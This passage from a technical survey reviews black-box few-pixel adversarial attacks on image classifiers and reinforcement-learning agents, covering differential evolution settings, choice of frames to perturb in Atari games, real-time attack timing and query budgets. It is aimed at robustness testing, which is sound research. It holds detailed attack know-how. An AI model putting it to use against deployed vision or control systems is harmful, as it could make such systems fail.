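| (x, y, value₁, value₂, value₃, value₄) | A flickering pixel, with a separate brightness in each frame |

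The second encoding changes the input least, but its frame number has only four possible values, which is awkward for differential evolution. Running a separate search for each frame avoids this but takes up to four times as many queries. The third encoding can imitate motion, which may be effective against an agent that uses the stack to work out where the ball is going.

All three encodings alter the processed image. To search for a pixel on the original screen instead, the tester encodes its screen position, alters the raw frame, and repeats the greyscale conversion and shrinking for every candidate. The effect is usually weaker because shrinking blends the altered pixel with its neighbours. A change to a single raw frame also affects later decisions, so a fitness based only on the current decision does not capture its full effect.

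### One-pixel searches on image classifiers

In the one-pixel study by Su and colleagues, each candidate described one pixel as (x, y, red, green, blue). They kept 400 candidates for at most 100 generations, with F = 0.5 and no crossover, so each trial candidate was the mutant itself. The initial positions were uniformly random. The initial colours followed a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127, which puts about 32% of the values outside the permitted range, so some form of repair is needed from the start.

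The paper's formula for the mutant, a + F(b + c), almost certainly contains a misprint, because differential evolution uses the difference b − c. With F = 0.5, the printed version would double the coordinates on average. A typical column in a 32 by 32 image is about 16, so the average mutant would land at about 33, just outside the image. The paper describes the formula as the usual one, and a later paper by the same authors prints the minus sign.

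Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes such as cats, dogs and ships. The researchers trained three networks and attacked 500 images on each. The first set of images came from the data competition site Kaggle, whose version of CIFAR-10 includes rotated and blurred images and some with random bad pixels. For each image they ran nine targeted searches, one for each wrong class, with the probability of that class as the fitness. They counted an untargeted success if at least one of the nine worked. They also ran true untargeted searches on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

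| Network | Kaggle images, pooled from nine searches | Original images, pooled from nine searches | Original images, one untargeted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.71% | 22.67% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 32.00% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 30.33% | 31.40% |

The often repeated claim that one pixel fools a network on most images comes from the Kaggle column. Pooling does not seem to have inflated the figures much, since one untargeted search did about as well as nine targeted ones in the last two columns. The gap is more likely due to the choice of images. The Kaggle sample included images the networks had already got wrong, whereas on the original set the researchers attacked only correctly classified images. For the original set, they also changed two of the networks slightly and, to save time, reduced the search to 300 candidates and 50 generations,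 at least for the targeted attacks. The original-image figures are the better guide to how often one pixel makes a network misclassify an image it had got right.

On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they attacked 150 images and changed the label on 16.04%. The fitness was the probability of the true class, so a single untargeted search could succeed with any wrong class. The images measured 227 by 227 pixels, about 50 times as many positions as in CIFAR-10, but they did not enlarge the search, so a longer one might have done better. The network, AlexNet, was also only about 57% accurate before any attack.

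Changing more pixels raised the untargeted success rate on the Kaggle images. With three pixels, it rose from 68.71% to 86.53% on the all-convolutional network, and with five, it rose from 72.85% to 86.34% on Network in Network.

Su and colleagues also compared their method with changing random pixels to random colours. On the Kaggle images, random search succeeded on 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% of images for the three networks, in the order of the table. The advantage of differential evolution looks large, especially on VGG16, but is hard to interpret because the budget for random search is unclear. Su and colleagues describe it as 100 attempts per image, but also say that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. If random search had only 100 attempts, its budget was far smaller, and its success on nearly half the images for one network would mainly show that sensitive pixels were common and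 easy to find.

### Do the settings matter?

In a follow-up, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), in *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution*, tried different values of F and different kinds of crossover. They allowed five pixels and added a penalty for strong colour changes. The fitness to minimise was

0.25 × (probability of the true class) + 0.75 × (total colour change, scaled by 256)

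Their crossover treated a pixel's position and colour as two units, and a trial could take each one back from its target. Their rates are the reverse of Storn and Price's CR, so a rate of 0.1 means the trial nearly always keeps the mutant's version. A tester who copies "crossover 0.1" from this paper into standard software would get almost the opposite behaviour.

On the all-convolutional network with both crossover rates at 0.5, the results for F were as follows.

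| F | Images fooled | Average colour change per channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.63% | 20.32 |
| 0.5 | 71.46% | 24.66 |
| 0.9 | 72.00% | 25.71 |

The success rates are practically the same. With 500 images per setting, chance alone produces differences of about three percentage points. The nine crossover settings at F = 0.5 also fall within that margin, from 70.86% to 72.29%. Su and colleagues conclude that crossover does not help, and suggest that a harmful position and its harmful colour belong together. That is plausible, but the data show only that no setting made a clear difference. On the other networks, F = 0.5 did better for VGG16 (61.28% against 56.49%) and F = 0.1 for AlexNet (31.87% against 26.69%), so there is no reason to expect one value to suit every agent.

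The smaller colour changes at F = 0.1 led the researchers to suggest that sensitive pixels may lie in clusters, so that short steps from one reach others that need less distortion. Such clustering would suit differential evolution, which works best when candidates near a good one also tend to be good. But suppose one sensitive pixel lies on the bat in Pong and another on the ball. The difference between them might move a third candidate 48 columns across the screen, where there is no particular reason to expect a sensitive pixel. Until the population gathers around one spot, the search may be little better than random sampling.

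The evidence for clustering is indirect, because a small F also makes colour changes smaller, so the search could have reduced the distortion by adjusting the colours of pixels it had already found, even without clusters. In the one-pixel study, fitness sometimes fell smoothly over the generations and sometimes dropped abruptly from one generation to the next. The smooth falls fit gradual improvement near a good pixel, while the abrupt drops look more like chance finds. For a particular agent, a tester can check for local structure directly by moving a promising pixel to each of its eight neighbours, which takes eight queries. If the score gap changes unpredictably, differential evolution has little local structure to use.

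Another finding may carry over more easily. In the 2019 study, the pixels altered in successful attacks were dense in the middle of the images and rare at the edges. Su and colleagues take this to mean that the search mostly alters the main object. In a game the important objects may be anywhere, so a tester should not start the search only in the middle.

### Searches that stop improving

A search can stop improving in two ways. In premature convergence, all the candidates cluster around a mediocre pixel, so the differences between them become tiny and later mutants can't move far from it. In stagnation, the candidates remain spread out, but none of the mutants they can produce improves on them.

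Stagnation is easiest to see in a small population. With ten candidates, a fixed F and no crossover, each target has 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 possible mutants. If no target has a mutant that beats it, the population will never change again. Rounding makes stagnation more likely because many of the mutants produce the same image.

The tester can tell the two apart by tracking the spread of the candidates and the number of successful trials in each generation. If the candidates have bunched together, the usual remedy is a larger F or NP, or a restart from new random positions. If they are spread out but no trials succeed, drawing a new F for every mutant lets the search reach many more positions. Accepting ties helps when the cause is a plateau. But a search may also stall because the image has no sensitive pixel within the chosen limit, and the tester can't determine whether this is the cause from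 the population alone.

### Using the return: robots' joints

In the classifier studies a candidate needed one query. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, used differential evolution with the return as the fitness, so each candidate needed whole episodes. They did not alter what the robot observed. They altered the torque, or turning force, at each joint, as a faulty motor might. If the agent asks for torque aᵢ at joint i, the joint delivers

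(1 + δᵢ)aᵢ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The values δᵢ stay fixed for the whole episode. The search needed no access to the network, only the rewards from the simulator.

Otomo and colleagues targeted two simulated robots that had learned to walk: the four-legged Ant, with 8 joints, and the two-legged Humanoid, with 17. They used the best/1 rule with CR = 0.7 and a random F between 0.5 and 1, clipped the values at ±ε, and accepted ties. The population had 15 candidates per joint, or 120 for Ant and 255 for Humanoid. They averaged each candidate's total reward over 100 episodes, so one generation on Ant took 12,000 episodes.

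They compared differential evolution with two other methods. Random search drew fresh values of δ each time and kept the best. Numerical gradient descent estimated each joint's effect on the reward by finite differences, then moved all the joints in the direction that lowered the reward. Each method searched for 1,250 minutes on Ant and 2,250 on Humanoid. Equal time is a fair basis for comparison because simulation presumably took up nearly all of it.

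On Ant, differential evolution found the most harmful perturbation and converged fastest. In 1,000 further simulations at each perturbation strength ε, its perturbations clearly reduced the reward once ε reached 0.3. At ε = 0.5, the most harmful one strengthened the joints of three legs by 33% to 49% and left the fourth leg almost unchanged, which unbalanced the robot and tended to make it fall. Most of the final population strongly altered the hip and ankle of the same leg, which was the main leg the robot used for walking. The final population can therefore help with diagnosis, and a map of the final positions would do the same in a pixel search.

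On Humanoid, differential evolution did about as well as random search, and its perturbations left the reward unchanged at every strength up to 0.5. The researchers suggest that Humanoid had fallen often in training and learned to recover, or that torque errors affect walking less when fewer feet touch the ground. The tie is weak evidence about how the two search methods compare, because there may have been no harmful perturbations for either to find.

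The Ant result is good evidence that differential evolution can work with noisy returns, but weaker evidence that it can find sensitive pixels. A joint that is 40% too strong probably behaves much like one that is 45% too strong, so nearby candidates have similar returns, but changing neighbouring pixels may not produce similar returns. Ant also has only eight joints, and every candidate sets all of them, whereas a pixel search must first find the right location in the image.

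Noise is a particular problem for the one-to-one selection rule because a candidate that gets an unusually low average by luck keeps that score, and later trials must beat it. In a comparison by Vesterstrøm and Thomsen, reported by Price and colleagues, differential evolution gave the best average result on 17 of 23 test functions. It was clearly worse on two, one of which had random noise added to every evaluation. Otomo and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over 100 episodes, and remeasuring survivors, as described earlier, would reduce it further.

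### Differential evolution on an agent's pixels

Two searches of the preprint literature found no study that runs differential evolution over an agent's pixels, although one could exist elsewhere. Su and colleagues used the method to search over pixels when attacking classifiers, and Otomo and colleagues used it to search over torques when attacking agents. Anyone who applies it to an agent's pixels is combining these two approaches without published evidence that this works well.

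The closest work uses other optimisers, such as Qu and colleagues' genetic algorithm. Huang and colleagues tested SEBA on simulated robots that see through images. The image-based black-box methods they compared it with were SimBA and Square, and neither is a form of differential evolution.

*Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice* (2024) is a benchmark for optimisers that reuse earlier solutions. Its problems include few-pixel attacks on game-playing agents, again run with genetic algorithms. One of its methods puts the best candidate from a finished search on one attack into the initial population for the next. Differential evolution can do the same in step 1, with the remaining candidates drawn at random. This should help most when two frames are nearly alike, since a pixel that weakened the agent's preferred action in one has a fair chance of doing so in the other. It needs no extra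 queries, because the reused candidate replaces a random one.

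## Choosing which frames to perturb: the Atari evidence

The searches described so far work on one image, but an Atari agent makes hundreds or thousands of decisions in a game. Searching for a sensitive pixel at every decision uses many of the queries on moments when a wrong move does no harm. In 2019, Qu and colleagues therefore studied how few pixels and how few frames are enough to make an agent fail. Their study is still the main evidence on few-pixel perturbations of vision-based agents.

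### One to ten pixels

Qu and colleagues tested agents from four training algorithms on six Atari games. They assumed black-box access to the agents' action probabilities and used a genetic algorithm to search each chosen frame. The population held ten candidates, each giving a column, a row and a brightness for every pixel it changed. The fitness was the score gap D, which is positive when another action scores higher than the original one. The search stopped at the first success or after 400 evaluations, which is 40 populations. This is a small search compared with Su and colleagues' one-pixel work on classifiers, where the starting population alone used 400 evaluations.

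The researchers let the attack change between one and ten pixels and ran each experiment 30 times. In Breakout, one pixel cut the return by more than half for all four agents. Across the six games, most agents failed with four pixels or fewer. These figures measure harm to the agent's performance in the game, which a count of changed actions would not. The search skipped frames in which the agent was less confident than average, so the attack achieved these results without altering every frame.

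The meaning of "one pixel" is not entirely clear here, because a candidate doesn't specify which of the four stacked images to change. The search could alter the same position in all four images or in only one. The paper's figure of about 0.01% of the input fits four images (0.014%) better than one (0.0035%), but Qu and colleagues may have divided one pixel by the 7,056 positions in a single image, which also gives 0.014%. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the paper's code first, since one reading changes four times as many inputs as the other.

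### Confidence as a guide

To choose frames, Qu and colleagues used the normalised entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how undecided the agent is:

H(s) = −[Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)] / log n

Here n is the number of actions. H is 1 when the agent assigns every action the same probability and 0 when it assigns one action a probability of 1. The search perturbs a frame only if H is below a threshold.

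Suppose an agent with four actions gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 in one frame, and 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 in another. H is 0.12 for the first frame and 0.92 for the second. With a threshold of 0.5, the tester searches the first and skips the second. Choosing frames this way requires no extra queries, because the agent's normal output already contains the probabilities.

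The idea that confident frames matter most comes from earlier work. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, studied how often an attacker needs to perturb the input, and used the agent's estimate of its future reward to choose when. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the agent's action probabilities instead. In Pong, an agent strongly prefers one direction when the ball is about to reach its bat and has little preference when the ball is far away. In their example, a perturbation at step 84 sent the bat down when it should have gone up, and the agent lost the point, while a perturbation at step 25 had no effect on the score.

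Lin and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between the most and least preferred actions,

c(s) = max over a of π(a|s) − min over a of π(a|s)

and perturbed the frame when c reached a threshold. Over five Atari games and two training algorithms, perturbing about 25% of the steps did as much damage on average as perturbing all of them. Their perturbations were small changes to the whole image, which they calculated from the network's gradients.

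The two measures can disagree. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 give c = 0.48, and so do 0.61, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13. Entropy is 0.57 for the first frame and 0.79 for the second, so the first ranks as more important by that measure. But in that frame the agent probably has two good moves and two bad ones. A search that accepts any changed action will most likely stop after switching the agent from one good move to the other, which does no harm. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by pushing the agent towards its least preferred action. A tester who uses D without a target would do better to select frames by the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is large only when a single action stands out.

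The agent's action also tends to be hardest to change in confident frames. In the earlier example, D starts at −0.96 in the confident frame and at −0.10 in the undecided one. With only a few hundred queries per frame, a search may rarely succeed in confident frames and succeed mostly in undecided ones, where the choice of action matters less. The tester should therefore try several thresholds and record both the share of successful searches and the loss of return at each.

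Qu and colleagues apply softmax to a deep Q-network's value estimates, so the entropy also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Values of 10.0, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7 give an entropy of 0.996, so the agent looks almost completely undecided. Dividing the values by a temperature of 0.1 before softmax lowers the entropy to 0.68, and a temperature of 0.01 lowers it to almost zero, although the network and its value estimates are unchanged. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to 1. A fixed threshold that suits one agent may therefore select every frame or none for another. Qu and colleagues partly avoided this in the tests with one to ten pixels by using the agent's mean entropy as the threshold, since the mean shifts with the scale.

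### Six frames in Breakout

The most extreme result in the study is for the DQN agent in Breakout. When the search altered one pixel in each of six frames, out of about 535, the agent's return fell from its normal 224 to 13.7, a loss of 94%. In Breakout, the player loses a life by missing the ball, so a few wrong moves at critical moments can ruin a game.

Searching only six frames also takes fewer policy queries. At 400 evaluations per frame, the maximum is 2,400, compared with 214,000 for all 535 frames. The saving is smaller if the search also tried other frames and failed.

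I would not treat this result as typical, because it comes from one agent in one game, and DQN agents seem to be fragile. Lin and colleagues found them easier to damage than agents trained with A3C in most of the games they tried, although Pong was an exception. Changing one pixel cut the return by more than half for all four Breakout agents, which is better evidence of a general weakness, but that attack involved many more frames.

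### Reusing the previous frame's pixel

A warm start begins a search from an earlier solution, as described above for differential evolution. In a game, the natural choice is the previous frame's solution, because consecutive frames usually look much the same. If the old pixel still works, the search ends after one query. If it works in nine frames out of ten and the search uses all 400 queries in the tenth, the average is about 41 queries per frame.

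*Frame-Correlation Transfers Trigger Economical Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a follow-up by Qu, Ong and colleagues, is about this kind of reuse. *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice* cites it as a way to speed up the search for each perturbation. The gain will depend on how quickly the image changes and whether the pixel's effect depends on a moving object. For example, a pixel that looks like a ball may lose its effect as soon as the real ball moves.

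Perturbing only a few selected frames can make warm starts less useful. Six frames out of 535 are on average about 90 decisions apart, or six seconds of play at normal speed, so the pixel found for one frame may be a poor starting point for the next. The selected frames may still look alike, because the ball repeatedly comes down to the bat. A tester can store each successful pixel with its frame and start each new search from the pixel whose frame looks most like the current one. Comparing stored images takes some computation but no policy queries.

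A search that always starts from the last successful pixel is less useful for diagnosis, because it will tend to find the same weakness repeatedly and miss others. Running some fresh searches on the same frames would show whether the agent has one sensitive spot or many.

### Searching while the agent plays

An attacker can't pause a live game, so using 400 queries per decision at 15 decisions a second requires 6,000 queries a second.

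The deadline may be even shorter. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that the game produces 60 images a second, or one about every 17 milliseconds. They subtract the agent's response time, which leaves roughly 16 milliseconds to prepare and insert a perturbation. The attacker would need to make about 25,000 queries a second to fit 400 into that time.

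The deadlines they report for Pong imply that their DQN agent responded in about 0.4 milliseconds, and an agent trained with PPO, another common algorithm, in about 1 millisecond. At those speeds, 400 queries sent one at a time would take around 150 milliseconds for the DQN agent and 390 for the PPO agent. An attacker could fit in about 40 queries to the DQN agent before the next image, or 16 to the PPO agent. Faster hardware would help, as would submitting several candidates together if the agent accepts batches. Frame selection reduces the total number of queries in a game, but the attacker still has to meet the deadline in each chosen frame.

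An attacker who wants to alter all four images in the stack must rewrite the agent's memory, because the three earlier images are already stored there when the newest one arrives. Tekgul and Marchal argue that someone with this much control would not need a carefully designed perturbation. If Qu and colleagues' search did alter all four images, the same objection would apply to using it as a live attack, but it would still be a valid test of the network.

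Tekgul and Marchal compute the perturbation beforehand. They record one episode, keep the frames in which the agent's preferences between actions are stronger than average, and calculate a single perturbation that changes the action in as many of those frames as possible. Against the DQN agent in Pong, with changes of at most 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the preparation took about 36 seconds and inserting the perturbation took 0.03 milliseconds. The agent went from winning by 21 points to losing by 21. A version that applies the same change to every image in the stack was nearly as effective, with an average return of −19.8.

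Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PGN*, pursued the same goal by training a network to produce a perturbation for each frame of four Atari games. Both methods need the agent's weights and may alter every pixel slightly, so neither shows that one fixed pixel would work throughout a game. A black-box tester could look for such a pixel by applying each candidate to many recorded frames, using one query per frame. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on game-playing agents.

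### When confidence is misleading

An agent can be confident at moments when a mistake would do little harm. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found this in the racing simulator TORCS (*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020; this is a different Sun from the 2021 study). Lin and colleagues' rule tended to choose moments when the car was driving straight. The agent had strong preferences there because it could earn high rewards, but the car was in little danger until it neared a corner. The rule had to perturb about 80 of the 400 steps in an episode to do as much damage as Sun and colleagues did by perturbing one.

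Their "critical point" method predicts the consequences of a mistake before choosing the frame:

1. Train a model to predict the next state from the present state and action.
2. Predict where the agent will be a few steps later if nobody interferes.
3. Repeat the prediction for each possible sequence of wrong actions.
4. Attack if the worst sequence moves the outcome far enough from the normal one.

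The tester has to define what "far" means for each task. For the car, Sun and colleagues used the distance from the centre of the road. For Breakout, they combined the distance between ball and paddle with the chance that the ball would fall. This is much more work than calculating an entropy, and they used about 20 million frames to train the prediction models.

The method needed two perturbed steps in both Pong and Breakout, while Lin and colleagues' rule needed six and five respectively. Sun and colleagues also trained an adversary to choose when to perturb, rewarding it with the negative of the agent's reward, and this needed three steps. These counts can't be compared directly with Qu and colleagues' six frames, because the Breakout test probably covered one life and not a whole game. Five steps made up 4.5% of its decisions, which implies about 110 decisions in total.

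The Breakout paddle missed the ball only after at least two wrong actions, so a pixel that changes the action at a critical moment can still do no damage by itself. Sun and colleagues could assume they would get both wrong actions because they used a strong gradient-based method. A few-pixel search that succeeds in half the frames would get two in a row only a quarter of the time, if its successes are independent.

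A tester with a simulator can rank frames without training a prediction model, by using the saved-state method described earlier for estimating action values. At each frame, the tester saves the state, forces each action in turn, and lets the agent continue. If no action leads to a noticeable loss, no one-frame perturbation can either, and the search can skip that frame. With 535 frames, four actions and 20 steps of play after each, this takes 42,800 environment steps and about as many policy queries. A full search on every frame would take five times as many queries, although 20 steps may be too few in games where the harm appears late. Forcing the wrong action twice in a row would catch cases like the Breakout paddle.

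### Timing rules without action scores

Computing entropy requires action scores, which many black-box testers can't read. In *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020) compared several timing rules, including one that uses only observations, actions and rewards. They trained this rule with a population-based search to lower the agent's total reward. Another rule used the action values and adjusted a weight for each action during the episode. The table gives the average rewards for their DQN agents.

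| Task | No attack | Random timing | Rule from Lin and colleagues | Weighted action values | Learned without scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 30.2 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Collecting bananas | 12.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| Driving from camera images | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The rule without scores did almost as well as Lin and colleagues' rule, and much better than random timing on the arm. This is encouraging for black-box testing, but the comparison has weaknesses. Yang and colleagues limited random timing to 40 perturbed steps and gave Lin and colleagues' rule a threshold, so the two may have perturbed different numbers of steps. They also averaged over three kinds of disturbance, one of which blanked the entire observation. A rule that picks good moments to blank the image may not pick moments when changing one pixel can change the action.

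Learned timing has become more common since then. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a threshold can't identify the right moments to attack if it doesn't account for an attack's long-term effect. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes the Tentative Frame Attack for continuous control, where there is no short list of actions from which to calculate an entropy.

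In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on agents driving a car left across traffic. Their learned adversary perturbed between two and three and a half steps per episode on average and caused collisions in 88% to 98% of episodes, depending on the agent and the type of perturbation. Attacking at every step perturbed 17 to 23 steps and caused collisions in 79% to 100% of episodes. Without an attack, the agents crashed in at most 20% of episodes. The agents' inputs were the speeds and positions of nearby vehicles, not images. Fan and colleagues describe the method as black-box, but they create the perturbations with two methods that normally require gradients, so only the choice of when to attack would carry over directly to a gradient-free search.

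### Few-pixel studies since 2019

No one appears to have independently replicated Qu and colleagues' experiments. Their follow-up concerns the speed of the search, and *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice* uses the problem to compare optimisers, not to check the original findings. The 2019 study did not run differential evolution on the same frames, so it provides no estimate of how many queries that method would need.

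The agents are also old, and developers now have ways to train more resistant ones. Tekgul and Marchal tested a Pong agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method to withstand small changes. It won by 21 points when every pixel could change by up to 0.01, but lost by an average of between 14.6 and 21 points when the limit was 0.02. Turning one pixel from black to white changes it by 1, fifty times the limit at which this agent failed. Resistance to small changes doesn't guarantee resistance to few-pixel perturbations, so a tester has to search for those separately.

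## Setting the query budget and knowing what it can find

Qu and colleagues allowed 400 evaluations per frame, while Su and colleagues allowed up to 40,400 per search (400 starting candidates plus 100 generations of 400). Whether such a budget is large depends on how many perturbations exist and what share of them work. The tester can calculate the number of perturbations in advance and, although the share that work is unknown, can use a random search to put an upper limit on it.

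### Counting the candidates

An 84 by 84 image has 7,056 positions. With 256 brightness levels, one grey pixel has 7,056 × 256 = 1,806,336 possible settings, or 14,112 if the tester tries only black and white. For k pixels with v levels each, the number is

C(7056, k) × vᵏ

where C(7056, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 7,056 positions.

| Pixels changed | Black or white only | All 256 levels | Time to try every black or white setting |
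|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,112 | 1.8 million | 6 seconds |
| 2 | 99.6 million | 1.6 trillion | 11 hours |
| 3 | 468 billion | about 10¹⁸ | 6 years |

The times assume that queries run one after another at 0.4 milliseconds each, roughly the speed of Tekgul and Marchal's DQN agent in Pong. The counts assume that a pixel has the same brightness in all four stacked images. If its brightness can differ between images, a one-pixel change has 112,896 possible settings in black and white, and about 30 trillion with all 256 levels.

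### When to try every candidate

Trying both black and white at every pixel takes 35 times as many queries as Qu and colleagues allowed per frame, but only six seconds. Scanning all 535 frames of a Breakout game this way would take about 50 minutes. The scan shows whether turning any single pixel black or white changes the action, and it maps the sensitive pixels. A tester therefore has little reason to use differential evolution for single-pixel changes to greyscale frames when the agent is simulated and fast.

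Some of the original experiments also used more queries than a scan of the extreme colours would have needed. Trying every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image at the eight extreme colours (red, green and blue each at 0 or 255) takes 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 queries. Su and colleagues report that their searches on the three CIFAR-10 networks took 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on average. One scan would have replaced all nine of their targeted searches on an image, since each query returns the scores for every class.

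The comparison reverses for larger images or when more pixels are changed. An ImageNet picture of 227 by 227 pixels has 412,232 ways to set one pixel to an extreme colour, ten times the largest number of evaluations in one of their searches. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) gives the same rule for slightly smaller images: a search that uses only extreme values should have a budget below the total number of settings, because otherwise a full scan would be better.

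A black-and-white scan can miss a pixel that works only at some intermediate brightness. As a partial check, the tester can try the other 254 levels at the 20 positions where the scan came closest to changing the action, which takes 5,080 more queries. The scan can also guide a search for combinations of pixels. *CornerSearch*, the method in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), tries every pixel at the eight extreme colours, ranks the results and draws combinations from the top of the ranking.

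### What a random search can find

Suppose a share p of all candidates would change the agent's action, and the tester draws candidates uniformly at random. Each draw fails with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all B of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴮ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴮ

| Share of candidates that work | 110 queries | 400 queries | 4,000 queries | 40,400 queries |
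|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 33% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 4% | 33% | 98% |

The same formula also gives an upper limit on the share of candidates that work when a random search finds none. If 400 random candidates all fail, solving (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.75%. If the true share were higher, 400 failures in a row would have less than a 5% chance of happening, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.75% of candidates work. Up to about 105 of the 14,112 black and white settings could still be sensitive. For a budget of B candidates, the 95% limit is roughly 3/B.

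Random draws sometimes repeat, which wastes queries. If only one of the 14,112 settings works, a random search needs about 42,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding it, three times as many as a full scan. Scanning the settings in random order avoids repeats. If the budget runs out early, the settings tried so far are still a random sample, so the upper limit on p still holds.

The formula applies to a single frame, so using it with an average over frames can mislead. Suppose half the frames have no sensitive pixel, and in the other half 0.2% of candidates work. The average is 0.1%, and for that value the table gives a 98% success rate with 4,000 queries. The actual rate is 50%, and a larger budget cannot raise it. A success rate that stops rising may therefore mean that the search has already broken nearly all the frames it can.

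### What a failed evolutionary search shows

The 0.75% limit does not apply to 400 failures by differential evolution, because its candidates depend on one another. With a population of ten, only the first ten candidates are independent random draws. The search builds the other 390 from earlier candidates, and many of them may be close to the same few positions. The ten random failures alone show only that p is below about 26%. The other 390 failures add some evidence, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much.

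Repeated searches from fresh random populations are independent, so the formula applies to whole searches. If 30 searches of 400 queries all fail on the same frame, the chance that one such search succeeds there is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. This takes 12,000 queries, nearly as many as a full black-and-white scan, and it limits only the search method's success rate on that frame, not the number of sensitive pixels.

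With a fixed number of queries, differential evolution has a better chance than random search only if the scores lead it towards sensitive pixels. Suppose just one of the 14,112 settings changes the action, and the tester sees only the action. Nothing then guides the search until it finds that setting. If the setting is equally likely to be anywhere, any method that tries B different settings finds it with probability B/14,112. That probability is 2.8% for 400 queries, and reaching 95% takes 13,407 queries. Action scores can improve these odds, but only if the image has the local structure discussed earlier.

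### Theoretical lower bounds

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, derived a more general lower bound. They ask how many yes-or-no queries an attacker needs to do at least half the damage that full knowledge of the classifier would allow. The attacker knows the task and the training method but not the training examples. The argument is short:

1. With q yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^q possible sequences of answers.
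2. The attacker's final plan depends only on those answers, so there are at most 2^q possible plans.
3. If each plan works against at most a share β of the classifiers that training could have produced, all the plans together cover at most 2^q × β of them.
4. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker therefore needs at least log₂((1 − κ)/β) queries.

For the single hidden pixel, with β = 1/14,112 and a 95% chance of success, the bound is 14 queries. The search actually needs 13,407, because each query rules out only the setting it tests. To get near 14, each query would have to rule out about half of the remaining settings. A tester could try altering half the image at once, but such a large change would probably affect the action for other reasons.

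Głuch and Urbanke also proved stronger results for two artificial tasks. Against a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of training examples. For a simple neural network, it must grow with the number of input dimensions. Both results apply to changes that can touch every dimension but are limited in overall size (L2 norm), so neither gives a minimum budget for finding a sensitive pixel in an agent's input.

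*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives a related definition that is closer to the tester's problem, based on the number of queries an adversary needs to produce an attack on a given set of points. It distinguishes adaptive queries, which depend on earlier answers, from a list fixed in advance. A full scan is a fixed list that is certain to find any perturbation in the set it covers. Differential evolution is adaptive and may need far fewer queries when a sensitive pixel exists, but a failed search does not prove that there is none.

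### When each candidate takes whole episodes

The calculations so far assume one query per candidate. When the fitness was the return, the search by Otomo and colleagues took 12,000 episodes per generation on the Ant robot (120 candidates at 100 episodes each) and 25,500 on Humanoid. Their published algorithm also measures each existing candidate again before comparing it with its trial. If their code does the same, the figures double to 24,000 and 51,000, though measuring again would make lucky scores less likely to survive.

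One generation of the same design on the Breakout agent, which makes about 535 decisions per episode, would take 6.4 million policy queries and as many environment steps. That many queries would cover a full black-and-white scan of 455 separate frames. At normal game speed, the generation would take five days, although a simulator can run much faster.

For a perturbation that lasts one decision, the tester can avoid most of this with the saved-state method described earlier. That method does not work for a pixel that stays altered throughout the game. Scanning all 14,112 settings at 100 episodes each would take 1.4 million episodes, or about 1.6 years at normal speed, so differential evolution is more useful for such a pixel than in a search on one frame.

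### Dividing the budget

For a search that uses action scores, the total number of queries is

frames × restarts × population × (generations + 1) × repeats

where the extra 1 counts the starting population. With 40,000 queries, a tester could search 100 frames with 20 candidates for 19 generations, or one frame with 400 candidates for 99. A deterministic agent needs no repeats.

The starting population samples the image at random, and later generations help only if they can use its results to find better candidates. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) used 200 starting candidates on medical images. A larger population raised the success rate only in rare cases and slowed the search considerably. To check whether later generations improve the search enough to justify their queries, a tester can run a random search with the same budget on a few frames. If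 the random search succeeds about as often as differential evolution, a larger first population or more frames would be a better use of the queries.

Altering more pixels requires a larger query budget. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks with 400 candidates and 75 generations, and found that the attack became weaker as it altered more pixels. A two-pixel attack can always match a one-pixel attack by leaving the second pixel unchanged, so the weaker results must come from the search rather than the networks' robustness. The researchers concluded that 75 generations were too few for two or three pixels and raised the limit to 1,000, or about 400,000 evaluations. Their networks also add random noise internally, so noisy scores may have contributed to the problem.

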